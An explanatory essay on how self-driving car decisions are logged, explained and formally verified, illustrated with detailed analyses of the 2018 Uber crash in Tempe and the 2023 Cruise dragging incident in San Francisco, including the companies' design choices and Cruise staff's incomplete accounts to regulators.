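# Explaining self-driving car crashes and proving limits on unsafe driving

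## How a self-driving car decides, and what it means to explain or verify it

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that can steer, accelerate and brake without a human driver for all or part of a journey. Its automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive it while engaged. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0, where a human does all the driving, to Level 5, where no traffic situation requires a human driver. Robotaxis already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but only within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the developer built the system for. Quartz (2026) reported that cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo notes that its current cities get no appreciable snow.

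When a self-driving car crashes, investigators want to know why it acted as it did. Before a car goes into service, engineers would like proof that it cannot take certain dangerous actions. Explanation and proof both depend on how the car turns sensor data into actions such as braking, and on how much of that process people can inspect.

### From sensor data to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second, about 27 miles an hour, when a pedestrian walks into its lane 30 metres ahead and stops. A modular system handles this in separate stages, one after another. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into perception, localisation (finding the car's own position), planning and control, with system management, which includes data recording, alongside. Engineers often treat tracking and prediction as stages too.

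Perception turns camera images, radar returns and laser scanner distance measurements into a list of objects. In this example, one object is a person-sized box with a position, the label "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Tracking links that box to boxes from earlier moments to form a single object with a speed and a direction. Prediction extends the track into the future, usually as several possible paths, since the pedestrian may walk on to the far kerb or stay put. Planning compares the car's possible manoeuvres against those paths and selects one, in this case braking at 4 metres per second squared. Control converts the plan into brake pressure. If all this takes half a second, the car travels 6 metres before the brakes engage and another 18 while it slows, and it stops 6 metres short of the pedestrian.

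If perception labels the pedestrian a drifting plastic bag for one extra second, every later stage works correctly on a wrong input, the car brakes a second late, and it hits the pedestrian at about 7 metres per second. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) write in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that engineers can trace an error in a modular system to its origin, but that the error also grows as it passes through later stages. A log of the intermediate outputs would contain the wrong label and the time it changed. Investigators read logs of this kind after a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The log would not contain the reason for the wrong label, because perception is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical settings adjusted on examples. A modular system therefore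 still has opaque parts.

An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one trained network that maps sensor data to a path or to controls. This is attractive because training tunes the whole network towards driving well, whereas a modular system may have a perception stage tuned to label objects and a planner tuned to something else. Atakishiyev and his co-authors say end-to-end systems improve safety and efficiency but lose explainability.

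An end-to-end system's log still holds the camera frames and the braking command, but the steps between them are recorded only as large arrays of unlabeled numbers. It has no entry for a pedestrian, no track, no set of predicted paths and no list of rejected plans. With a modular log, engineers can tell whether perception missed a pedestrian or found one whom prediction expected to walk clear. In an end-to-end log, both errors may appear only as late braking. Some designs reduce this difference by training several modules together with planning as the common goal, or by adding a readable output such as a map of the road users in the scene. Engineers then have to test whether the driving actually depends on that output.

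### What people ask after a crash

The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, describes an imagined case in which a self-driving car with no one inside hits a girl named Molly as she crosses a road alone. There are no witnesses. Omeiza and colleagues argue that a record of what the car observed and which road rules and signs it acted on would give investigators clues.

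Those clues bear on four questions. Investigators can often establish what happened, including positions, speeds and times, from video, marks on the road and a crash recorder, though recorders differ greatly in how much they keep. Finding out what the system computed, including its labels, predictions and plans, requires its internal data. What caused the outcome is harder to establish, because a cause is something without which events would have gone differently, and logs don't record what would have happened otherwise. Who is answerable depends on the law and on the standard of care that people expect of a manufacturer, an operator or a safety driver.

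Omeiza and his co-authors, following the political scientist Richard Mulgan, say that accountability includes responsibility but also requires someone to give an account of the actions, a duty that person cannot share with others. Liability is a legal or financial responsibility. An engineer could therefore prove that a wrong label delayed the brakes without settling whether the developer should have found the fault in testing, or whether the operator should have sent the car down that street at that speed.

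Official guidance has been limited. In *2.8 Explainability*, a guide for the car industry, Omeiza and Kunze cite a recommendation from the UK's National Physical Laboratory to the Law Commission that investigators should be able to interrogate an automated system after an incident, and that the system should store key data from before, during and after it. Omeiza and Kunze point out that the consultation paper did not specify what this would require.

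### Replays, counterfactuals and faithful explanations

Log replay is the most direct way to investigate a driving system's decisions. Engineers feed the recorded data back through the same version of the software and check that it makes the same decision. If the decision differs, the reconstruction is missing something, perhaps the exact timing of the messages between stages. Once the decisions match, engineers can change one thing and run the software again. In the example, they would correct the label and see whether the planner now brakes in time. Developers have long done something similar after a safety driver takes over. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, describes how companies work out afterwards whether the car would have crashed if the human had not stepped in.

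Once the altered decision changes the car's motion, replay is no longer enough, because the recorded images come from the wrong place. A simulator has to supply what the sensors would have picked up and how other people would have moved, which can introduce errors. In *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021) simulated more than 1,000 variants of a scene in which a pedestrian hesitates while crossing in front of a car, and found several dozen violations of their safety requirements. They then staged some of these variants on a test track with a real car and a robotic dummy. The track runs broadly agreed with the simulation and included one collision, but the car's path differed significantly from the simulated one. Such an error could reverse the answer for a crash that depended on a metre's difference in position.

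A counterfactual is a statement or simulation of what would have happened if one stated thing had been different. Many counterfactuals are usually true of a single crash. If perception had labelled the pedestrian correctly at once, the car would have stopped 6 metres short. If the car had been travelling at 10 metres per second instead of 12, it would have stopped 2.5 metres short even with the wrong label. The arithmetic gives no reason to call either the wrong label or the speed the cause and the other a background condition. People make that choice by comparing what happened with what they think should have happened, such as a lower speed on a crowded street.

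Counterfactuals also help detect explanations that are convincing but wrong. A plausible explanation makes sense to the person who hears it, while a faithful one describes what produced the decision. For example, a car might brake near a pedestrian and display the pedestrian as the reason, when the network was responding to the brake lights of the vehicle in front. Passengers would accept the explanation, and engineers who relied on it would think the car reacts to pedestrians when it may not. One check is to delete the pedestrian from the input and run the network again. If the car brakes just as hard, that is evidence against the explanation but doesn't refute it, because the pedestrian and the brake lights might each have been enough to make the car brake. A careful experimenter would therefore also run the network with only the brake lights deleted, and then with both deleted.

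Omeiza and Kunze report that researchers usually assess faithfulness with tests such as disturbing the input, and use user studies to assess whether people find an explanation intelligible, plausible or useful. Work on driving, they report, has mostly relied on user studies. In one such study, participants who heard why the car had not done something else did better at the study's tasks in most driving events than those who heard other kinds of explanation. That finding is useful for designing a display, but it doesn't show that the explanations matched the car's computation, which is what an investigator needs to know after a crash.

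### Model, specification and proof

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a specification in every case the model covers. According to Fremont and colleagues, the analysis has to start from models of the system and its surroundings and a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. The braking example is simple enough to verify by hand.

The model is a car travelling at speed *v* when a stationary obstacle appears at distance *d*. The car does not speed up, its brakes act within half a second, and from then on it slows by at least 4 metres per second squared until it stops. The specification is that the car never reaches the obstacle. The claim is that the specification holds whenever

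*d* > 0.5*v* + *v*²/8.

The car travels at most 0.5*v* metres before the brakes act. Braking from speed *v* at 4 metres per second squared takes another *v*²/(2 × 4), or *v*²/8, metres, and harder braking takes less. The total is therefore less than *d*. At 12 metres per second, the car needs a little over 24 metres. The proof covers every speed and distance that satisfies the inequality, an infinite number of cases, without any test drives.

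On an icy road where the brakes manage only 2 metres per second squared, the same car needs 42 metres to stop. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply there because the model assumes stronger braking. The specification has gaps too, since a car that never moves satisfies it, and so does one that stops so sharply that a lorry hits it from behind. The model also assumes that the car registers the obstacle as soon as it appears, and that assumption failed in the case of the plastic bag. Fremont and colleagues point out that verification can guarantee safety only inside the stated operational design domain, and they judged in 2021 that existing methods did not scale to systems with complex learned perception.

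Testing has the opposite strengths. A test covers only one case, but it can use the real car, with its real sensors and any faults its designers didn't anticipate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulations and on a University of Michigan test track. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times the human rate. The tests also found previously unknown unsafe situations. Testing can reveal a poor system quickly, but it takes far longer to show that a system is good.

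### How many miles would it take?

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without killing anyone, and its operator wants to claim that the fleet's true fatality rate is below *r* deaths per mile. If the rate were exactly *r*, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To make the claim with 95% confidence, the operator needs that chance to be no more than 5%, so that luck is an unlikely explanation for the clean record. Solving (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *r*). The numerator is about −3 and, for a very small *r*, the denominator is almost exactly −*r*, so the fleet needs to drive about 3/*r* miles without a death.

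The natural choice for *r* is the death rate of human drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), which makes 3/*r* about 273 million miles. The agency's early figure for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). That lower rate raises the requirement to 294 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 rate of 1.09 and arrived at 275 million miles, which they calculated would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about twelve and a half years.

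The requirement of about 3/*r* assumes no deaths during the test. A single death raises it to about 4.7/*r*, or some 430 million miles at the 2025 rate. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a threshold, would take enough driving to expect about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock put this at 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is close to the first of these figures but does not mean the company had almost passed the test. The formula assumes no deaths, and Waymo's published comparison groups fatal crashes with those that cause serious injury, so it does not show whether the assumption holds. The national rate also covers every kind of road, and Waymo advises against using a national average as the benchmark for its cities. The system also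 changed over those miles. Waymo judges each software release separately before deployment, partly through a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Miles driven under an old release count towards a new one only if the new one is no worse.

For more common events, the crash data are already informative. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by IIHS, the US insurers' road-safety institute, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers in the same places, with only about 50 million driverless miles of data. Waymo's own comparison, over its full mileage, works out at about 3 crashes with serious injury or worse, compared with 58 expected at the human benchmark rate. These results are strong, but they are averages, so they can't be used to determine whether the car would brake for a pedestrian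 who stops in the lane at dusk, or to explain to Molly's family why it didn't.

An explanation of a crash covers the details of one past event, such as the pedestrian involved and a one-second delay. A proof covers every case in a model, including cases no car has met yet, but it doesn't apply to roads the model doesn't describe.

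## Tempe, 2018: reading a decision from the system's own logs

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She died at the scene. There was no crosswalk where she crossed, but the road was dry and lit by street lamps. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The automated driving system had been in control for the previous 19 minutes.

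The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, adopted its final report 20 months after the crash. Uber's system was modular and recorded each stage's output, so investigators could follow the decision from stage to stage.

### The last six seconds

The table below combines the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), with its more technical *Vehicle Automation Report*. "Other" was the system's label for an object it could not identify, and "static" means that the software predicted no movement. The label in the first row came from the radar, and all the later ones came from the lidar, a laser scanner on the roof.

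| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response to the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static; not in the car's path | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static; not in the car's path | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, next to the car | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane | None |
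| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static; not in the car's path | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static; partly in the car's path | Plan to steer around it to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Steering plan no longer possible; action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Suppression ends; alert sounds; plan for a gradual slowdown |
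| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | – | – | Operator brakes |

The car was already slowing a little when the software registered an emergency, because its route included a right turn at the next intersection. The system had planned this deceleration 3.6 seconds before impact. An investigator with only the speed record might well have mistaken it for the start of a reaction to Herzberg.

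Fortune (2018), reporting on the NTSB's preliminary findings two months after the crash, listed the labels in the order unknown object, vehicle and bicycle, and said the system recognized an emergency 1.3 seconds before impact. The final report instead begins with the radar's "vehicle" label and gives 1.2 seconds.

### Why each new label erased her movement

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its assigned goal (where an object of that kind was assumed to be heading) and its tracking history (where the sensors had already detected it). The software normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal, treated it as stationary, and counted it as a possible obstacle only if it was already directly in the car's path.

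When perception changed an object's label, the prediction stage stopped using the object's history. With only one usable position, the software could not measure the object's speed or direction, and in most of these cases it predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the label stayed the same at the next reading, the software had a short history to use again, but it also applied the goal associated with the label. It then predicted that the object would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car. Herzberg was walking across the lanes, and until the last moments neither prediction put her in the car's path.

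The logged positions still showed her crossing the road. According to the NTSB, she had just entered the left through lane 3.9 seconds before impact and was partly in the car's lane at 1.5 seconds. She crossed the left lane, which was 13.6 feet (4.1 metres) wide, in about 2.4 seconds, at a brisk walk of roughly 1.7 metres per second. Software that kept her positions up to 2.7 seconds before impact and assumed a steady pace could have predicted her arrival in the car's lane more than a second in advance. At 2.7 seconds, the car was about 52 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped by braking at a little under 4 metres per second squared. These figures are calculated from the logged speeds and reported positions, and they leave out any delay in the brakes. Even a planner bound by formal distance rules, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, would have needed a usable estimate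 of where she was going.

A stable "pedestrian" label would also have helped, because the software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured velocity only while the label stayed the same. But it would have helped less than one might expect, because the software gave pedestrians a goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. Yet Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for people crossing between intersections, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such people.

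### One second without braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or jerk (the rate at which braking changes) above 5 metres per second cubed. Limiting jerk keeps a car from lurching. When the software detected an emergency, it began "action suppression", a one-second period in which it held back its planned braking. During that second, it could check whether the hazard was real and calculate another path, or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators it added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres.

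If braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision, the car then braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

The second branch applied in Tempe. The car covered almost 19 of its last 22 metres while the software suppressed braking. The alert then sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on it. Because of a short communication delay, it is unclear from the data whether the gradual slowdown began before the operator took the wheel. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the car alerted its operator when suppression began, but the NTSB states in its final report that the car gave no alert at that point.

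The preliminary account was less detailed. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the NTSB's first findings, records Uber's explanation that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. That sounds as if someone had simply turned emergency braking off. The later reports describe a rule with thresholds, which makes it possible to ask what a different rule would have done.

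Suppose the car had begun full braking 1.2 seconds before impact. The following estimate is arithmetic from the logged figures, not an NTSB finding. The car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and the speeds recorded after that moment put it about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. Tempe police determined that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, about 9.0 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance would have been

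19.3² / (2 × 9.0) ≈ 20.7 metres.

On these assumptions the car stops about a metre and a half short of her, whereas it actually hit her at 39 mph. The margin is small. The NTSB also reports that the car was about 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds beforehand. Calculating from that figure, the car has only about 20.5 metres left at 1.2 seconds and reaches her at walking pace. If the brakes took 0.3 seconds to act, it would hit her at roughly 20 mph.

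Stopping in 22.3 metres requires braking at about 8.4 metres per second squared, which is more than Uber's limit of 7 but less than the car could manage. The software therefore classed the collision as unavoidable, although the car might just have avoided it. If Uber had removed the one-second delay but kept its limits, the car would still have been doing 30 to 35 mph at impact, because under the jerk limit the brakes would have needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared. Braking at that level from the first instant would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph. Uber later abolished action suppression, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, and raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed.

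The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module wasn't designed to choose between competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 of them, by slowing the car enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, later staged the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy. A standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

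### What the NTSB called the cause

In its probable cause, the formal statement that closes an investigation, the NTSB attributed the crash to the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed several contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB traced these three failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk with drugs in her system and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB did not mention the changing labels or action suppression in the statement.

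The evidence against the operator was strong. Her phone streamed a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and she looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. She told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators tag unusual events, but the tablet's data showed no interaction for the last 19 minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond.

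Uber had made such a lapse more likely. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras recorded its operators, but Uber rarely reviewed the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also its safety manager.

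The NTSB looked beyond the software because a system under development is bound to make mistakes. In its view, the danger of a wrong label on a public road depends on what other safeguards protect pedestrians. In Tempe, the operator was almost the only safeguard, since Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic braking and removed the second crew member. The NTSB did address the software in its 19 findings. It faulted Uber for not managing the known risk that its system would fail to classify a pedestrian crossing between intersections and predict her path. It also found that designing the system not to brake when a crash was unavoidable made testing more dangerous.

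This is a defensible way to choose a cause, but in the same report the NTSB writes that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse at it as failures become rarer. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. If we should expect a person in that seat to become inattentive, her distraction was a foreseeable failure of the arrangement, much as the wrong label was a foreseeable failure of the software. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, came close to this view in a concurring statement, where he called the crash "predictable and avoidable". The first sentence of the probable cause explains only the failure to correct the car and leaves out why the car needed correcting.

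The NTSB addressed its six recommendations to institutions. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to require developers to submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing risk, and to set up a group of experts to judge it. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same, and Uber to finish building a safety management system. None of the recommendations concerns labels, tracking or braking, which Uber had already changed. The NTSB's later page, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, lists the request to the association as closed in December 2020 and the one to Uber as closed in April 2024. It gives no closing date for the two addressed to the federal regulator.

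None of this settled who was liable. The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

### What the logs left out, and who supplied them

The logs show each label but not why the perception system assigned it, and the final report explains this inconsistently. One passage says that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The later analysis says that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing there, and it attributes the wrong labels to the difficulty of identifying objects. IEEE Spectrum followed the first version and reported that the system could not label anyone a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The second version fits better with the description of the prediction software, which had a provision for pedestrians outside crosswalks.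 The two versions call for different repairs. Engineers can quickly rewrite a rule that withholds a label, but a network that mistakes a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle needs better training, and then tests to check that the training worked.

The reports also do not isolate the effect of the lost tracking history. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software and reported that the new version labelled Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact, early enough to prevent the crash. But that version retained tracking history, allowed for people crossing between intersections, and contained other changes, so the result is evidence that the changes together worked on this one crash. To find out what the history rule contributed, engineers would have had to rerun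 the original software with only that rule changed, and neither NTSB report describes such a run.

Nearly everything known about the car's decision came from Uber. The company gave investigators a summary of the data and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. Its chief of staff, Noah Zych, was in the three-person group behind the NTSB's technical report, with an NTSB investigator and a director from Volvo. This cooperation was useful because outsiders could hardly have interpreted the system's labels and plans without the people who built it. But it also meant that the company under investigation supplied the main evidence and helped explain it.

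Investigators could check Uber's record of the car's motion around the impact against data from the Volvo's factory-fitted modules, and the two agreed. The modules' data contained no labels, predicted paths or braking plans, so Uber's logs were the only source for those. The NTSB notes that there are no requirements to record how an automated driving system operates, so Uber could have recorded less without breaking any rule. Access to a manufacturer's own data was later one of the issues in the lawsuit Benavides v. Tesla.

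## San Francisco, 2023: a manoeuvre after impact and a company's account of it

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car with nobody inside ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet along the road. She survived with serious injuries. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. Cruise commissioned the main public account of the crash itself, whereas a federal agency wrote the one for the Tempe crash. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what its staff had told officials. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides in the state, after blacking out parts of Exponent's as confidential.

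### Two collisions, 2.9 seconds apart

At about 9:29 p.m. the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car in the right-hand lane. The light turned green and both set off across the junction. A woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof and fell into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan had. The Nissan's driver fled.

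Cruise's software had tracked her as a pedestrian for about 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. Almost two seconds before that first collision, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a crash between them. According to Exponent, the planner checked whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's own, but not whether she and the Nissan might collide. The Cruise car was travelling at 17.6 mph when the Nissan hit her, held that speed for about a second, and then sped up slightly.

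The car's perception system began to lose track of the pedestrian within a second of the first collision and last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the car hit her. The car sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before contact, because it had detected an object ahead that it could not identify. It hit her at 18.6 mph, 0.5 mph below the top speed it had reached.

Exponent calculated that the car could have just avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before contact, allowing for the delay in the brakes. She landed in the lane at that same moment, 21.5 feet ahead of the car. Yet Exponent concludes that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because the software could have begun reacting to the first collision more than two seconds before the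 0.78-second deadline.

A rough calculation from Exponent's published speeds points the same way. Suppose the software had taken a full second to respond to the first collision, and then braked as gently as the car in the earlier worked example, with a half-second delay and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. At 17.6 mph, or 7.9 metres per second, it would have needed

0.5 × 7.9 + 7.9²/8 ≈ 11.8 metres.

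It had about 15 metres left, so it would have stopped roughly 3 metres short of her.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, used the same two reports but judged the car's driving more harshly. His *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) starts earlier, while the woman was still crossing the Cruise car's lane. During those 2.6 seconds the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted, correctly, that she would be out of its lane by the time it arrived. Koopman objects that speeding up towards a person leaves less time for surprises. He thinks it may also have broken California's traffic code, but this is arguable because the code requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks or take "any other action" necessary to protect them.

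Koopman's argument about what followed is stronger. The pedestrian stopped in a live traffic lane, a car hit her, and that car then braked hard. Koopman thinks any one of these events should have warned the software of a high-risk situation, and that it should not lose track of a person who has just been hit a few feet away. He also argues that the self-driving car could have stopped in time if it had reacted as soon as she entered its lane. But she landed there at the last moment when braking could still have avoided her, which would have left the software no time to recognise her. The earlier warnings better support the claim that the car could have avoided her.

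Exponent also compared the car with a human driver. People typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and stopping from that speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, so a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too. The comparison is fair for judging whether the car drove worse than a person, but Koopman points out that developers promote these cars on their wide sensor coverage and superhuman reactions. He also accuses Exponent of changing the standard from one stage of the crash to the next.

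### Why the car drove on

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her. It started moving again a twentieth of a second later, with her underneath. Exponent traced this second movement through three steps.

First, the software got the location of the impact wrong. When Cruise's collision detection system registered a contact, it used the most recent object tracks to determine which side of the car had been hit. At that point the lidars detected little of the woman except one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The track therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and the system recorded a side impact.

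The software then ranked this side impact as less severe than a frontal one. Its rule for less severe impacts was an "outermost lane stop", meaning that the car should pull over to the edge of the road. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, and the car would have stayed where it was.

The third step involved an error in the stored map. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it met the rule's requirement without moving. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled, and the software concluded that the car still had to pull over.

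The car reached 7.7 mph. One of its side cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but never labelled or tracked them. Her body was resisting the car's motion, which made the left rear wheel turn at a different speed from the others. The software treated this mismatch as a malfunction and ordered a stop. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Quinn Emanuel reports that it could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block while its software searched for a place to stop.

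In Tempe, the changing labels had erased the record of a pedestrian's movement. In San Francisco, losing the pedestrian's label did not affect what the car did after impact, because Cruise's collision software treated everything other than motor vehicles and large objects as a vulnerable person. The error about her location was enough to cause the manoeuvre.

Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. But by Exponent's description, correcting either error should have kept the car still. If the car had located the impact correctly, it would have made an emergency stop, and if its map had been correct, it would have detected that it had already pulled over. Two replays, each with one error corrected, would test this, but Exponent's published findings include neither.

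Koopman adds a third candidate, the rule that let the car move again without asking anyone after it had hit something its software presumed might be a person. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds, while it was still pulling over. If the car had been required to wait for them, the wrong location and the wrong map might not have hurt her further. Koopman suspects that earlier complaints about stranded robotaxis blocking traffic encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the lane quickly. He thinks a short wait is worth the disruption, since maps will always contain some mistakes. Exponent nearly concedes the point, saying that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without investigating.

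### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled the software in 950 driverless systems a month after the crash. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the federal road-safety regulator NHTSA, states that with the updated collision detection the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. The report does not describe the test behind that claim. The update covered only the car's second movement, after the impact, and the filing does not address a planner that ignores a crash in the next lane, a situation its designers had left out of those the car should respond to.

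Cruise estimated that, without the repair, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles when the crash happened. At a rate of one such collision per 10 million miles, a fleet would have about a 40% chance of at least one in 5 million miles. At one per 100 million miles, the chance would be about 5%. The crash is therefore consistent with the whole range, though it fits the higher rate better. The day after the crash, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had called it an extremely rare "edge case" and decided with his chief operating officer to keep the fleet on the road.

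### What officials saw and what staff left out

Cruise's staff learned of the dragging in stages. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that night. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues in a group chat that the car had moved with the pedestrian beneath it. By 6:28 a.m. staff had a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the whole sequence. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the day's main briefings began.

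Early news reports had blamed Cruise for the crash without mentioning the Nissan, and Cruise's executives were intent on correcting them. Staff told journalists that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", but it had stopped for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. They kept repeating the claim into the afternoon, when senior communications staff knew it was misleading.

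| Audience on 3 October | Video | Did anyone discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A clip that ended at about the moment of impact | No |
| San Francisco mayor's office | The full video, with connection problems | No |
| NHTSA | The full video, which cut out before the second movement; Cruise sent the file that afternoon | No |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed; Cruise uploaded the full video ten days later | No |
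| CPUC | None, and the two sides disagree on whether Cruise offered it; Cruise sent the file on 19 October | No |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, several times, without problems | Yes, after a fire official asked |

The company planned to show the video at the briefings without explaining it and wait for questions. Notes from the meeting that prepared staff for the NHTSA briefing call the car's second movement the "biggest issue", and staff had an answer ready in case anyone raised it. No one did, and staff did not bring it up. According to one employee's second-hand account, a colleague who attended the DMV briefing said afterwards that they were "kind of lucky they didn't ask".

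Most of the Cruise staff at that briefing recalled playing the full video for the DMV. The DMV said the footage ended at the first stop, and one Cruise employee remembered it the same way. A forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise probably played the full video, or tried to. It considers the dispute irrelevant because staff should have described the dragging whether or not the video showed it.

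Connection problems can't explain the omissions in the written reports. NHTSA requires a description of events before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the second movement out of its first report, filed the day after the crash, and out of its update a week later. It added the movement only in November, after General Motors pressed for it. In its written answer to the CPUC, Cruise said that the car had attempted to achieve a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a safe stop, by pulling out of the lane. Cruise did not say that the car had dragged a person while doing so.

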